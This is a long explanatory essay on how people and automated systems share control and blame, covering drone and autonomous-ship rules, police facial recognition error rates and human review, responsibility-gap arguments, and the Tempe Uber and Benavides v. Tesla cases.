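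EASA then paused its work on rules. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that the agency will reconsider once manufacturers have built and tested a "smart cockpit" that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and provide an automatic backup. As of late 2026, airliners still have two pilots at the controls during cruise.

### Who is the pilot of 20 drones?

American regulators are moving in the opposite direction for drones. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that under the current Part 107 rules, the pilot of a commercial drone or a team of observers must keep it in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would make flights beyond visual line of sight routine at or below 400 feet (120 metres).

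The FAA's proposal for drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) divides up a pilot's duties. The *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two positions for operators that need a full certificate. An operations supervisor is responsible for overall safety and security and makes sure that staff are properly trained. Flight coordinators oversee the drones directly and intervene if necessary. Neither position would require a pilot's certificate. Software flies the drones, and an approved data service can help keep them away from each other and from crewed aircraft.

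Pilot Institute quotes the FAA as making the supervisor the "final authority" over all of an operator's drones. The supervisor may therefore not be watching a given drone, and the coordinator who is watching it has an override but less authority. Perkins Coie, a law firm, notes that the FAA's proposal places responsibility on the operator, which is normally a company. The operator would also have to record who was assigned to each flight, so investigators could at least identify the coordinator afterwards.

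The FAA reasons that a certificate designed for someone in a cockpit does not suit a job with little flying. It explains that a pilot's role changes as drones become more autonomous (quoted in DroneXL, 2025). DroneUp, a drone company, wants to keep the remote pilot and considers "flight coordinator" an ambiguous replacement. The FAA is right that skill with a control stick matters less in this job. But a coordinator who has to intervene in an emergency still needs to understand weather, airspace and other aircraft, and a certificate is one way to check that. The proposal leaves much of this to the operator's training programme.

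It also doesn't set a fixed number of drones that one coordinator may oversee, since the FAA would judge such plans case by case. That seems wise, because how many robots an operator can handle depends heavily on the robots and on how often they need help at the same time.

#### Who gives way?

The proposal has caused a dispute about right of way. Drones would yield to all crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, but in some circumstances a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast would have to yield to the drone. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, lists exceptions, including aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and those over the most densely populated areas.

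A small drone is hard to see from a moving aircraft, and a pilot can't give way to something she hasn't noticed. The rule may encourage owners to install a transmitter, but until they do, it gives pilots a duty they may be unable to perform. In January 2026, the FAA reopened *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* for further comments on these provisions. The US Government Accountability Office later reported gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would communicate and avoid collisions.

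The FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. Ryan reported on 3 December that the White House office that reviews regulations had received the rule in July but had not finished reviewing it. The final version may therefore still differ from the proposal on all of these points.

### A ship's master on land

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has kept a single person in charge. In May 2026 it adopted a safety code for autonomous cargo ships, published in its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The code applies whether a crew ashore, software, or both operate the ship, and whether or not people are on board.

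Every autonomous ship should have a human master who is responsible for it in all modes of operation and able to intervene. The IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) adds that this applies even if the master is not on board. A master who is elsewhere would have to oversee the ship without a direct view from the bridge.

The code is more specific than the drone proposal about dividing work between people and software. For each mode, the operator should describe which functions are autonomous or remote, whether a person or a program performs them, who or what supervises them, and where each is located. A summary of this division accompanies the ship's safety certificate. A remote centre that runs several ships needs a separate staffing document for each. If a centre approved for one ship takes on a second, the authorities may have to review the assumptions behind its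 approval.

Under the code, a ship that leaves the conditions it was designed for should also enter a predefined fallback state and notify its crew and remote operators. The fallback state must not create an intolerable risk, and a ship may need more than one, since stopping could be safe in open water but dangerous in a narrow channel. Hutchins's navigators could improvise when their equipment failed because they were on the ship, but a master on land who has lost the connection has to rely on whatever the designers prepared.

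The code's requirement that crew and remote operators "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions without risk to the task looks too optimistic. Bainbridge's work on attention and fading skill gives good reason to doubt that anyone can promise this. The code also says that people should have "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation, and at sea there is often enough time. Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each, starting six nautical miles apart, will meet in 12 minutes, while an aircraft crew that receives a TCAS instruction has about half a minute.

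A master on land may also find it harder to stand up to the company. The main convention on safety at sea bars an owner from preventing the master from making a decision she considers necessary for safety. That protection was probably easier to use at sea, far from head office, than it will be in a control room the company runs.

The code took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary. In December 2026, IMO's committee was due to set up a group to plan how countries will collect experience with the code. IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, which would come into force in January 2032.

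### When should the machine overrule the person?

Who should have the last word depends partly on how much time there is. If a decision has to be made faster than a person can understand the situation, either the machine needs authority to act or, as with TCAS, the person needs a rule to follow its instruction. When there are minutes to spare, a person can check whether the machine has misread something.

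Speed is not enough, though, because the machine may be wrong. What matters is how often it is wrong in the cases where the two disagree, which can be much more often than in general. Suppose pilots bring an aircraft close to a stall once in a million flights, and a sensor falsely indicates a stall once in 100,000 flights. In 10 million flights there will be 10 real cases and 100 false ones:

10 ÷ (10 + 100) = 9 per cent

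The sensor works properly on 99.999 per cent of flights, yet a pilot who resists the system would be right about 10 times out of 11. Two independent sensors would both be wrong only once in 10 billion flights, so if the system required them to agree, nearly every intervention would be justified. These figures are invented, and real sensors are seldom fully independent, since the same ice can block all of them. But the calculation shows why one sensor was a poor basis for overruling two pilots.

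A mistaken intervention also does less harm if the machine's power is limited. The original MCAS could repeat its movement until the pilots ran out of strength or altitude. The revised version acts once and leaves them enough control to recover. An error in an Airbus limit is more dangerous because the pilot cannot override the limit by pulling harder, so the system needs better data.

Whether a person or a machine has final authority, the other has to be able to predict how it will be used. Pilots need to know that a system exists, what triggers it, how to stop it and when it has switched itself off. A controller or remote operator needs to know what instruction the machine has just given. The machine needs a way to detect what the person is doing and whether she is able to act.

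It is difficult to detect that a pilot is incapacitated, because a pilot who has fainted and one who is letting the autopilot fly may both leave the controls alone. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved for a small aircraft in 2020, therefore prompts the pilot for a response. If the pilot does not respond, or a passenger presses a button, the system selects an airport and lands the plane. A pilot who recovers can switch it off.

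## What do people still decide when machines do the watching?

Garmin's Autoland takes over when a pilot fails to respond, but police camera networks usually leave the last step to a person. Software picks a face out of a crowd, and an officer decides whether to stop anyone. Other people have already decided whom the software looks for, how close a match has to be and where the cameras are placed.

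### From camera to officer

*Live Facial Recognition*, a guide from London's Metropolitan Police (the Met), describes the technology as a real-time aid for finding people on a watchlist. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, the Met mounted cameras on structures such as lampposts. Staff monitored the cameras remotely, and officers on the street looked for anyone who matched the watchlist. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

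The software turns each face into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for the faces on the watchlist. The comparison produces a similarity score, and a threshold determines whether the system declares a match (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024, *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*). If it does, a person compares the two pictures, and an officer decides whether to approach. People are thus involved mainly in deciding and acting, the last two of the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish.

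Police also search for faces after the event, starting from a picture such as a still from a security camera. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) describes the Italian police system, which compares the picture with a database of more than 10 million. The system returns the 50 most similar faces in order, without ever declaring a match, and an operator judges whether any of them is the right person. It returns 50 faces even when the person is not in the database, so the operator has to be willing to reject them all.

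### Decisions made before any alert

People decide who goes on the watchlist, and a reviewer who confirms that a face matches has no say in that decision. The Met's list includes people wanted by the police or the courts, but also people who are free under court-imposed conditions. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) describes a man whom a court had forbidden to hide his internet browsing history. Cameras in Lewisham flagged him, officers found that he was using a private browsing application, and he went to prison. In the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025), the campaign group Big Brother Watch said that most of the people the Met's system flagged were not wanted for arrest.

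The Met also sends its cameras to areas with more crime. This probably produces more arrests per hour, but people who live there pass the cameras more often than other Londoners, whether or not they have committed a crime.

The threshold is less visible than either of these choices, and its effect is easiest to see in numbers.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and the police are looking for 10 of them. The software finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else:

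99,990 × 0.001 = about 100 false alerts

About 100 of the 109 alerts, or 92 per cent, therefore identify the wrong person, even though the software handles 99.9 per cent of the other passers-by correctly. A reviewer who rejects 80 per cent of the false alerts and keeps all the correct ones still sends officers to 29 people, 20 of them wrongly.

A stricter threshold might cut the wrong flags to 0.01 per cent, or 10 false alerts, but the software might then find only 7 of the 10 wanted people. Whoever sets that threshold accepts missing two more wanted people in return for 90 fewer false alerts.

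Where people choose to put the camera can matter as much. At a place where 100 of every 100,000 passers-by were on the watchlist, the same software with the original settings would give 90 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so nearly half of its alerts would be right.

### What police forces report

Recent systems make far fewer mistakes than the one in this example. The Met's figures cover September 2024 to September 2025. The Western Australian figures come from a five-month trial that ended in October 2026, described in *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) gives the British Transport Police's results.

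| Force | Faces scanned | False alerts | Faces per false alert | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police | Over 3 million | 10 | About 300,000 | 962 |
| Western Australia Police | 1,380,882 | 9 | About 153,000 | 122 |
| British Transport Police | Over 500,000 | 1 | About 500,000 | None directly |

At the Met's rate, scanning 100,000 passers-by would produce a false alert about one time in three, instead of 100 false alerts. None of these figures measures how many people on the watchlists walked past undetected.

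Police prefer to divide false alerts by all the faces scanned, which gives very small percentages. Western Australia Police put its error rate at 0.00065 per cent, a calculation that Civil Liberties Australia disputes. But the system issued only 292 alerts, according to EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026), so about 3 per cent of them were wrong. An officer deciding whether to approach somebody needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong. At the Met, that share fell from 87.5 per cent in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025, according to South East Londoner.

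The two figures were far apart in the railway trial. It had the fewest false alerts per face of the three, but after scanning 330,000 faces it had produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Either hardly anyone on the watchlist used those stations, or the cameras missed those who did.

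#### Who gets stopped by mistake?

Officers spoke to six of the ten people whom the Met's system wrongly flagged, each for less than five minutes. The Met doesn't explain why officers did not stop the other four. An officer may have noticed the mistake, or lost the person in the crowd. In Western Australia, the police commissioner said that all nine false alerts led to an interaction. Officers therefore approached 15 of 19 wrongly flagged people across the two forces. Unless the forces leave out alerts that a reviewer rejected, the share of people not approached is far below the 80 per cent rejection rate in the example.

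Neither force arrested anyone because of a false alert, but a stop can still be unpleasant. In February 2024 Met officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after a false match, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents. The officers had better evidence than the camera and the authority to let him go, but they gave the alert more weight. Thompson and Big Brother Watch challenged the Met's use of the technology in court, and the Met won (Metropolitan Police, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*).

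Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved black people. The Met says the sample is very small and the imbalance is not statistically significant, but this is hard to judge without knowing the racial make-up of the crowds that walked past. If half the people were black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about one time in 18. If the crowds resembled London as a whole, where 14 per cent of people were black in the 2021 census, it would happen about once in 200,000 times. The crowds were probably not typical of London, because the Met chooses places by crime rate.

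### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

It can be hard to tell whether two photographs show the same stranger. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants first decided alone whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and gave a final answer.

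The system's help raised participants' accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent. They would have done better by copying it every time, so they must have overruled many of its correct answers. According to the published counts, participants switched from a wrong answer to the system's right one 1,513 times and from a right answer to its wrong one 138 times. Deferring to the system therefore improved scores, but police forces employ reviewers to catch the system's mistakes, and deferring is a poor way to do that. Participants who had been guessing gave up a right answer far more often than those who had felt certain.

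These were members of the public, but experience does not reliably solve the problem. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* describes a study of staff who check new passport applications. An algorithm could narrow more than a million people down to eight candidates that included the right person, but the staff's own accuracy limited how much this helped them.

Better software may make the reviewer's job harder. In an earlier study that Mueller and colleagues cite, participants missed a quarter of the pairs showing two different people when such pairs made up half of the total, and nearly half of them when they made up only a tenth. At the Met, fewer than one alert in a hundred is now false, so a reviewer has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, which is Bainbridge's problem again. The remaining false matches may also look more convincing, a difficulty that *Accuracy and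 fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images* mentions in connection with newer algorithms.

Another weakness of searches after the event is that an investigator may treat a possible match as proof. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that some investigators did not know such results were only intelligence, and that some made too few other enquiries before acting. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) adds that users had searched with blurred pictures and pictures of several people.

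### Can oversight make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human review can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

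Most research suggests that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies require. One study he cites, of an earlier London system, found that police judged matches to be correct at three times the real rate. If the checking doesn't work, he argues, requiring it makes a flawed system look acceptable without making it safer. It also moves blame from the managers who chose the system to the staff who operate it. After police in Detroit wrongly arrested a black man because of a false match, their chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, blamed a "horrible investigation" rather than the software.

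Green would require an agency to justify in writing why it needs an algorithm at all and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency could use the system only after public review and approval.

The accuracy of London's current system weakens part of this argument, since reviewers there have few false matches to miss. But Green's worry about legitimacy doesn't depend only on error rates. Promising that a person will check every alert doesn't address objections to the watchlist or the choice of neighbourhood, because that person has no authority over either. His proposal would at least open those decisions to challenge.

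#### The case for better-designed review

Green accepts that better design could improve human review but doubts that it could remove the problem. Mueller and colleagues found one simple improvement, which is to show reviewers the system's similarity score. They tested people in London on 160 pairs of faces, including 16 mismatches, with help from a real recognition system. One group saw the score, and another saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups became more accurate by about the same amount. But those who saw only the verdict leaned more towards "match", which made them more likely to miss a mismatch, and they trusted borderline verdicts as much as clear ones. Those who saw the score were more careful with borderline verdicts. The system made no mistakes on these faces, so the experiment doesn't show how many software errors the score would help people catch.

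The layout of candidate faces also affects people's mistakes. Naser and colleagues had 180 people look for a face among 50 candidates. When the face was not there, participants picked out fewer wrong people if they saw several candidates together in a grid than if they saw them one at a time or in a short column.

Green also suggests asking reviewers to decide before they see the software's answer. That is probably not enough, because Hua and colleagues' participants did this and still abandoned correct answers. A more promising method is to collect the reviewer's and the software's judgements independently and combine them statistically, which earlier studies found more accurate than either alone. This method suits passport checks better than live alerts, because reviewers of alerts see only pairs of faces that the software has already matched.

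### Two people to confirm a match

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, nobody may act on an identification from a high-risk remote biometric system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. One of them may be the person who operates the system. The rule doesn't cover one-to-one checks that someone is who they claim to be, such as those at a passport gate.

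In the earlier example, one reviewer failed to reject 20 of the 100 false alerts. A second reviewer who independently rejected 80 per cent of those would leave only 4, but two people's errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same lookalikes fool both. In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, separate groups of participants largely agreed on which mismatched pairs looked like the same person, with correlations of about 0.9. A second reviewer who can see the first one's answer would add even less. The second reviewer might also reject a correct match that the first had accepted.

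The exceptions are wide, since EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for a second reviewer in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. In these areas, a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. But the Act separately bans police from using live recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding abducted people or suspects in serious crimes.

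The two-person rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that summer postponed it and the other duties for this category of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Some police forces may have longer to comply. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, written before the amendment was adopted, gave 2 August 2030 as the expected deadline for high-risk systems used by public authorities.

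### Drones that arrive before the police

Unlike a fixed camera, a drone can fly to an incident, and more and more police forces in the United States send one to an emergency call ahead of their officers. The police in Chula Vista, California, started the first such programme in 2018 and now have 46 aircraft, according to UAS Vision's *Inside Chula Vista's Drone Program* (2026). Los Angeles made its pilot programme a permanent unit in August 2026, according to LAPD's *Drone as First Responder*.

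The drones often join a network of other machines. The Greeley Police Department (2026) in Colorado added them to a centre that already brought together traffic cameras, body-worn cameras, gunshot detectors, number-plate readers and live emergency calls. A drone can then inspect a place that another device has flagged.

People still direct the drones, usually from police headquarters. FAA's *Drone Debrief* says that licensed pilots deploy them and that the agency can quickly waive its rule about keeping a drone in sight. Software does part of the flying. In Orlando, pilots steer with a mouse and keyboard or a games controller, but a drone can also follow a vehicle automatically, according to Police1. This is a form of supervisory control, and as is common with linked machines, an error in one can carry over to another. If a plate reader misread one character and a pilot acted on it, the drone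 could follow the wrong car even if its tracking worked perfectly.

The pilot's most important decision may be whether officers need to go to the scene. Fritz Reber, who helped found Chula Vista's drone programme and later joined a drone manufacturer, told MITRE (2023), a US research organisation, that the programme's purpose was to get officers there quickly. In Fresno, California, drones have also replaced some officer visits. The Fresno Bee's *Calif. Police Department Expands Drone Program to Assist Officers* (2026) reports that three drones helped with 275 calls after the programme began in March. On 148 of them, the pilot identified a person or vehicle of interest before ground units arrived. Police closed about 20 per cent of the calls, roughly 55, without sending an officer.

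That saves time and may avoid some tense encounters, but the figures don't show how many of those calls would have led to no police action anyway, or whether a pilot ever closed one by mistake. A caller whose problem can't be seen from the air may not find out why nobody came, while someone a camera wrongly flags at least meets an officer and can object.

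## Who is to blame when a shared action causes harm?

If police stop someone because software made a false match, that person can complain to the officer. But the officer may blame the software, and its maker may reply that an officer made the decision. Similar disputes follow crashes involving automated cars. Some philosophers think that in certain cases nobody can fairly be blamed.

### The responsibility gap

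The best-known argument for this view comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is fairly responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns while it works can change the rules it follows, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fully predict or control what it does.
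3. Some of these machines will cause harm that nobody had enough control to prevent.
4. Nobody is therefore fairly responsible for that harm.

The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from its manual what to expect. If the machine works as described, she is responsible for how she uses it, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns from experience which ground is easy to cross, then drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to do that, and the programmer can say that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

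The argument is weakest where it moves from unpredictability to a lack of responsibility. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, points out that someone who knowingly uses dangerous and random equipment can sensibly be responsible for the harm it does. Likewise, a company may know that some journeys will end in a crash without knowing which ones. Matthias partly accepts this in a footnote about lifts that learn, saying that a manufacturer who could not foresee a particular failure might still be responsible for selling the lift without a proper warning.

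The argument also fits today's driverless taxis less well than it fits the Mars vehicle. Waymo tests new software before releasing it to the fleet, so somebody approved each version. When its cars began driving past stopped school buses in 2025, the company could trace the fault to one release. Engineers may not be able to explain every decision a neural network makes, but they can decide whether the network is good enough to release.

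Even if a responsibility gap did remain, victims could still be compensated. Nyholm describes a proposal by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin that all users of automated cars should pay for the harm together, through a tax or compulsory insurance, because they all create the same kind of risk. The philosopher John Danaher objects that people also want to punish someone, and an insurance payment doesn't satisfy that wish. The book chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a responsibility gap is not necessarily a problem.

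### Nyholm's questions

Nyholm thinks the responsibility gap mostly disappears once we stop treating automated cars as independent agents. A car can pursue a goal, follow traffic rules and defer to a supervisor, but it can't discuss its reasons or defend them against criticism. People also choose its destination and its safety rules. He therefore describes its driving as a collaboration in which people are in charge.

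He compares this with an adult and a child who rob a bank together. The robbery is the adult's idea, and the adult supervises while the child holds the gun and does most of the work. We would hold the adult responsible, so the amount of work each partner does is a poor guide to blame.

Nyholm suggests five questions for identifying which people are responsible. The table applies them to a privately owned car with Level 2 assistance and to a driverless taxi.

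| Question | Assisted car | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises it? | The driver | The company, with a remote assistant when the car asks for help |
| Who can start it, take over or stop it? | The driver | The company, though a passenger may be able to stop it |
| Whose preferences determine its driving style? | Mainly the manufacturer's, within settings the driver chooses | The company's |
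| Who is best placed to observe it on the road? | The driver | The company, through the car's sensors |
| Who broadly understands how it works? | The manufacturer, and the driver to some extent | The company |

For the taxi, the answer to nearly every question is the company. The passenger chose where to go, but she has no duty to watch the road and can't steer.

Nyholm thinks it makes sense to hold the driver of an assisted car responsible when she actively supervises it and would take over if necessary. But when a company keeps monitoring and updating the cars it has sold, the owner sets the goal and the company determines how the car reaches it. Nyholm calls dividing responsibility in such cases very difficult and gives no rule for weighing the owner's role against the company's. He also accepts that real gaps in responsibility could arise if people lost control of a machine and could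 not stop it.

His account is convincing for the taxi but weaker for the assisted car, because it assumes that the driver can supervise. Bainbridge's work and the takeover experiments give good reason to doubt that drivers always can, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that it would be unfair to expect constant attention from people whose cars rarely crash.

### Meaningful human control

A stricter test is whether people have meaningful control over a machine. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for such control in 2018, mainly with autonomous weapons in mind, though they also applied them to cars.

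- Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If people want a car to avoid pedestrians, it should slow down when someone steps into the road.
- Tracing means that its actions lead back to at least one person, among those who designed or operate it, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold her responsible for its effects.

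Like Matthias, they draw on a theory of control by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, but they reach a more hopeful conclusion. They argue that people can have meaningful control over a machine without steering it or predicting each movement, so an engineer can have such control over how a car behaves on a street the engineer never sees.

A system can meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose a driverless taxi stops at a dark traffic light to wait for a remote assistant's confirmation and blocks an ambulance. The car fails the tracking condition because it doesn't respond to the ambulance, which almost anyone would accept as a reason to move. But it can still meet the tracing condition, since engineers wrote the rule that makes it wait and could have foreseen the result.

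Conversely, a car can track human reasons even though nobody meets the tracing condition. An assisted car might respond well to pedestrians, for example, while its owner wrongly believes it needs no supervision and each engineering team understands only its own part. The problem may stay hidden until the car makes a mistake.

Whether there is a responsibility gap therefore depends mostly on tracing. In Tempe, the car was badly controlled because Uber's software failed to respond to an obvious reason to stop. But people at the company had decided to hold back emergency braking and understood the consequences, so they could still be held responsible.

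The usual objection is that these conditions are hard to measure. A passenger in a hurry, a cyclist and a city's traffic department have different reasons, and the tracking condition doesn't determine whose should count most. It is also unclear how much an engineer or driver has to understand. Two inspectors could disagree about whether the same car meets the conditions, and there is no test to settle the matter.

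Courts apply a vague standard when they decide whether someone took reasonable care, so vagueness alone doesn't make a standard useless. It is a bigger problem for an engineer who has to show that a car is ready for sale. She could test whether drivers understand the system's limits and whether the system responds to a list of situations, but somebody would still have to choose the situations and the pass mark.

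### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries more that people will blame the wrong person than that they will blame nobody. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what she calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the blame when the whole system fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of her examples is Air France flight 447. The pilots made serious mistakes, but blaming only them ignores the blocked sensors and the misleading stall warning.

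#### The Tempe prosecution

The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits Elish's description fairly well. Uber settled with the dead woman's husband and daughter within two weeks. In March 2019 a county prosecutor said there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020 a grand jury charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

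A criminal court punished only the person in the driver's seat. The managers who had removed the second employee and the engineers who had chosen to delay emergency braking faced no charges.

But the safety driver bore some responsibility, because she could probably have prevented the death if she had been watching the road. The idea of a crumple zone is most persuasive when the person could have done very little. The NTSB also spread the blame more widely than the criminal court did.

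Criminal courts and safety investigators differ partly because they have different purposes. Criminal courts punish individual guilt, which is easier to prove against someone filmed looking down than against a company whose staff each made part of a bad decision. Safety investigators look for anything that could prevent another crash.

#### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide fault between a person and a company. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot assistance on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through a junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h). It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

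In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains. McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the victims' side. The jury put the losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was

$129 million × 0.33 = about $42.6 million

Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists Tesla's compensatory damages as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, bringing its total to about $243 million. Tesla had reportedly rejected a $60 million settlement offer.

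The victims' lawyers argued that the car should have had three features:

- a restriction to the roads for which Tesla had designed Autopilot
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

They also said that Tesla had not warned drivers well enough and that the name "Autopilot" was misleading.

Tesla (2025) replied that McGee alone caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla also said that no car in 2019 could have prevented the collision.

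That is a strong argument about braking. Business groups that support Tesla add in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that braking for objects outside the lane could make a car stop for hazards that are not there. The argument is weaker for the other two features, a driver-monitoring camera and a restriction to mapped motorways. Cadillac had been selling a car with both since 2017. They would not have stopped a car already speeding towards the junction, but either one might have kept McGee from relying on Autopilot there.

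The verdict supports only part of Elish's account. The jury assigned most of the fault to the nearest human, but it also faulted the car's design and punished the company much more heavily. It mattered that the victims were bystanders. Marquette Law School points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers. If a driver's family had sued and a jury had divided the fault in the same way, the family would have received nothing in most US states. The driver's larger share of the fault would have protected the manufacturer from paying.

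#### What the courts have done since

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict against Tesla and said the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the regional federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending.

The court seems more likely to reduce or cancel the punitive damages than to overturn the finding of fault. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the whole judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would cut them from $200 million to about $128 million. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, argues for no punitive damages, or at most an amount equal to the compensation. It cites a 2025 ruling in which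 a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages against Tesla on similar facts.

One of the foundation's reasons is that a third party, McGee, was mainly at fault. This is close to what Elish warns about, since a driver's mistake becomes a reason not to punish the manufacturer. But the foundation has a fair point that punitive damages require proof of very serious wrongdoing, which a defective design doesn't establish by itself.

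Dividing the fault also depends on evidence that the manufacturer often holds. According to Electrek, Tesla told the victims' side that certain crash data did not exist, an independent researcher later recovered it, and the judge then penalised the company in October 2025. Tesla had argued in August that the judge had already rejected a claim that it withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith.

In 2023 a jury cleared Tesla in the first trial over a death blamed on Autopilot (Nayak, 2023, *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn’t at fault in first lawsuit*). The driver had been drinking, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. One verdict is weak evidence of how juries usually decide, and Tesla has since settled other cases, so no jury will divide the fault between driver and car in those. They include one over a pedestrian's death in Arizona,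 which Chen (2026) reported in June in *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*, and another settled in September, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

### Whom do people blame?

Experiments give a better idea of how people generally assign blame. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked people to read about a car that killed a pedestrian and rate how far each driver was to blame and had caused the death. A journal published a later version in 2020 with the same central finding.

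Each shared car in the stories had a main driver and a standby driver who could intervene, and either could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course, but the standby driver wrongly swerved into a pedestrian. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the standby driver failed to intervene, so both made a mistake.

When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver. In the first two studies, with 786 and 382 people, participants rated the driver who erred about 60 points higher on blame than the other driver. Whether the driver who erred was a person or a machine made no significant difference.

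When both the person and the machine made a mistake, participants blamed the person more, by about 17 points in the first study. A machine that was the main driver received an average blame score of 57 when a person was on standby, but 68 when another machine was, although the main driver had done the same thing. In the second study, a fully driverless car scored 76, while the machine in a shared car scored 60 as the main driver and 49 on standby. Participants rated people and machines as equally competent, so a belief that machines are less capable doesn't explain the difference.

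A third study, with 586 people, did not find this pattern. The drivers in its scenarios had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. The effect may therefore depend on whether people see the crash as an oversight or as a deliberate choice.

Awad and colleagues conclude that juries could be too lenient towards faulty automation, and that national safety rules might work better than lawsuits. The *Benavides* jury did assign more fault to the driver, but its $200 million penalty is hard to call lenient. Jurors also hear weeks of evidence about a company's decisions, while the study's participants read a short scenario.

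Newer research is mixed. In 2022 Niek Beckers and colleagues in the Netherlands found that people mainly blamed the driver of a partially automated car even when they recognised that the automation had made her less able to avoid the crash, which is good evidence for Elish's worry. But in 2021 Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers for mistakes in difficult situations, whether the situation was harder for a human or for an automated car.

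These findings are compatible. People may judge a machine harshly when it drives alone, but still put most of the blame on a person who was supposed to be watching it. If so, a manufacturer could face less blame for the same faulty software simply because it had assigned someone to watch.

### Can responsibility belong to the arrangement?

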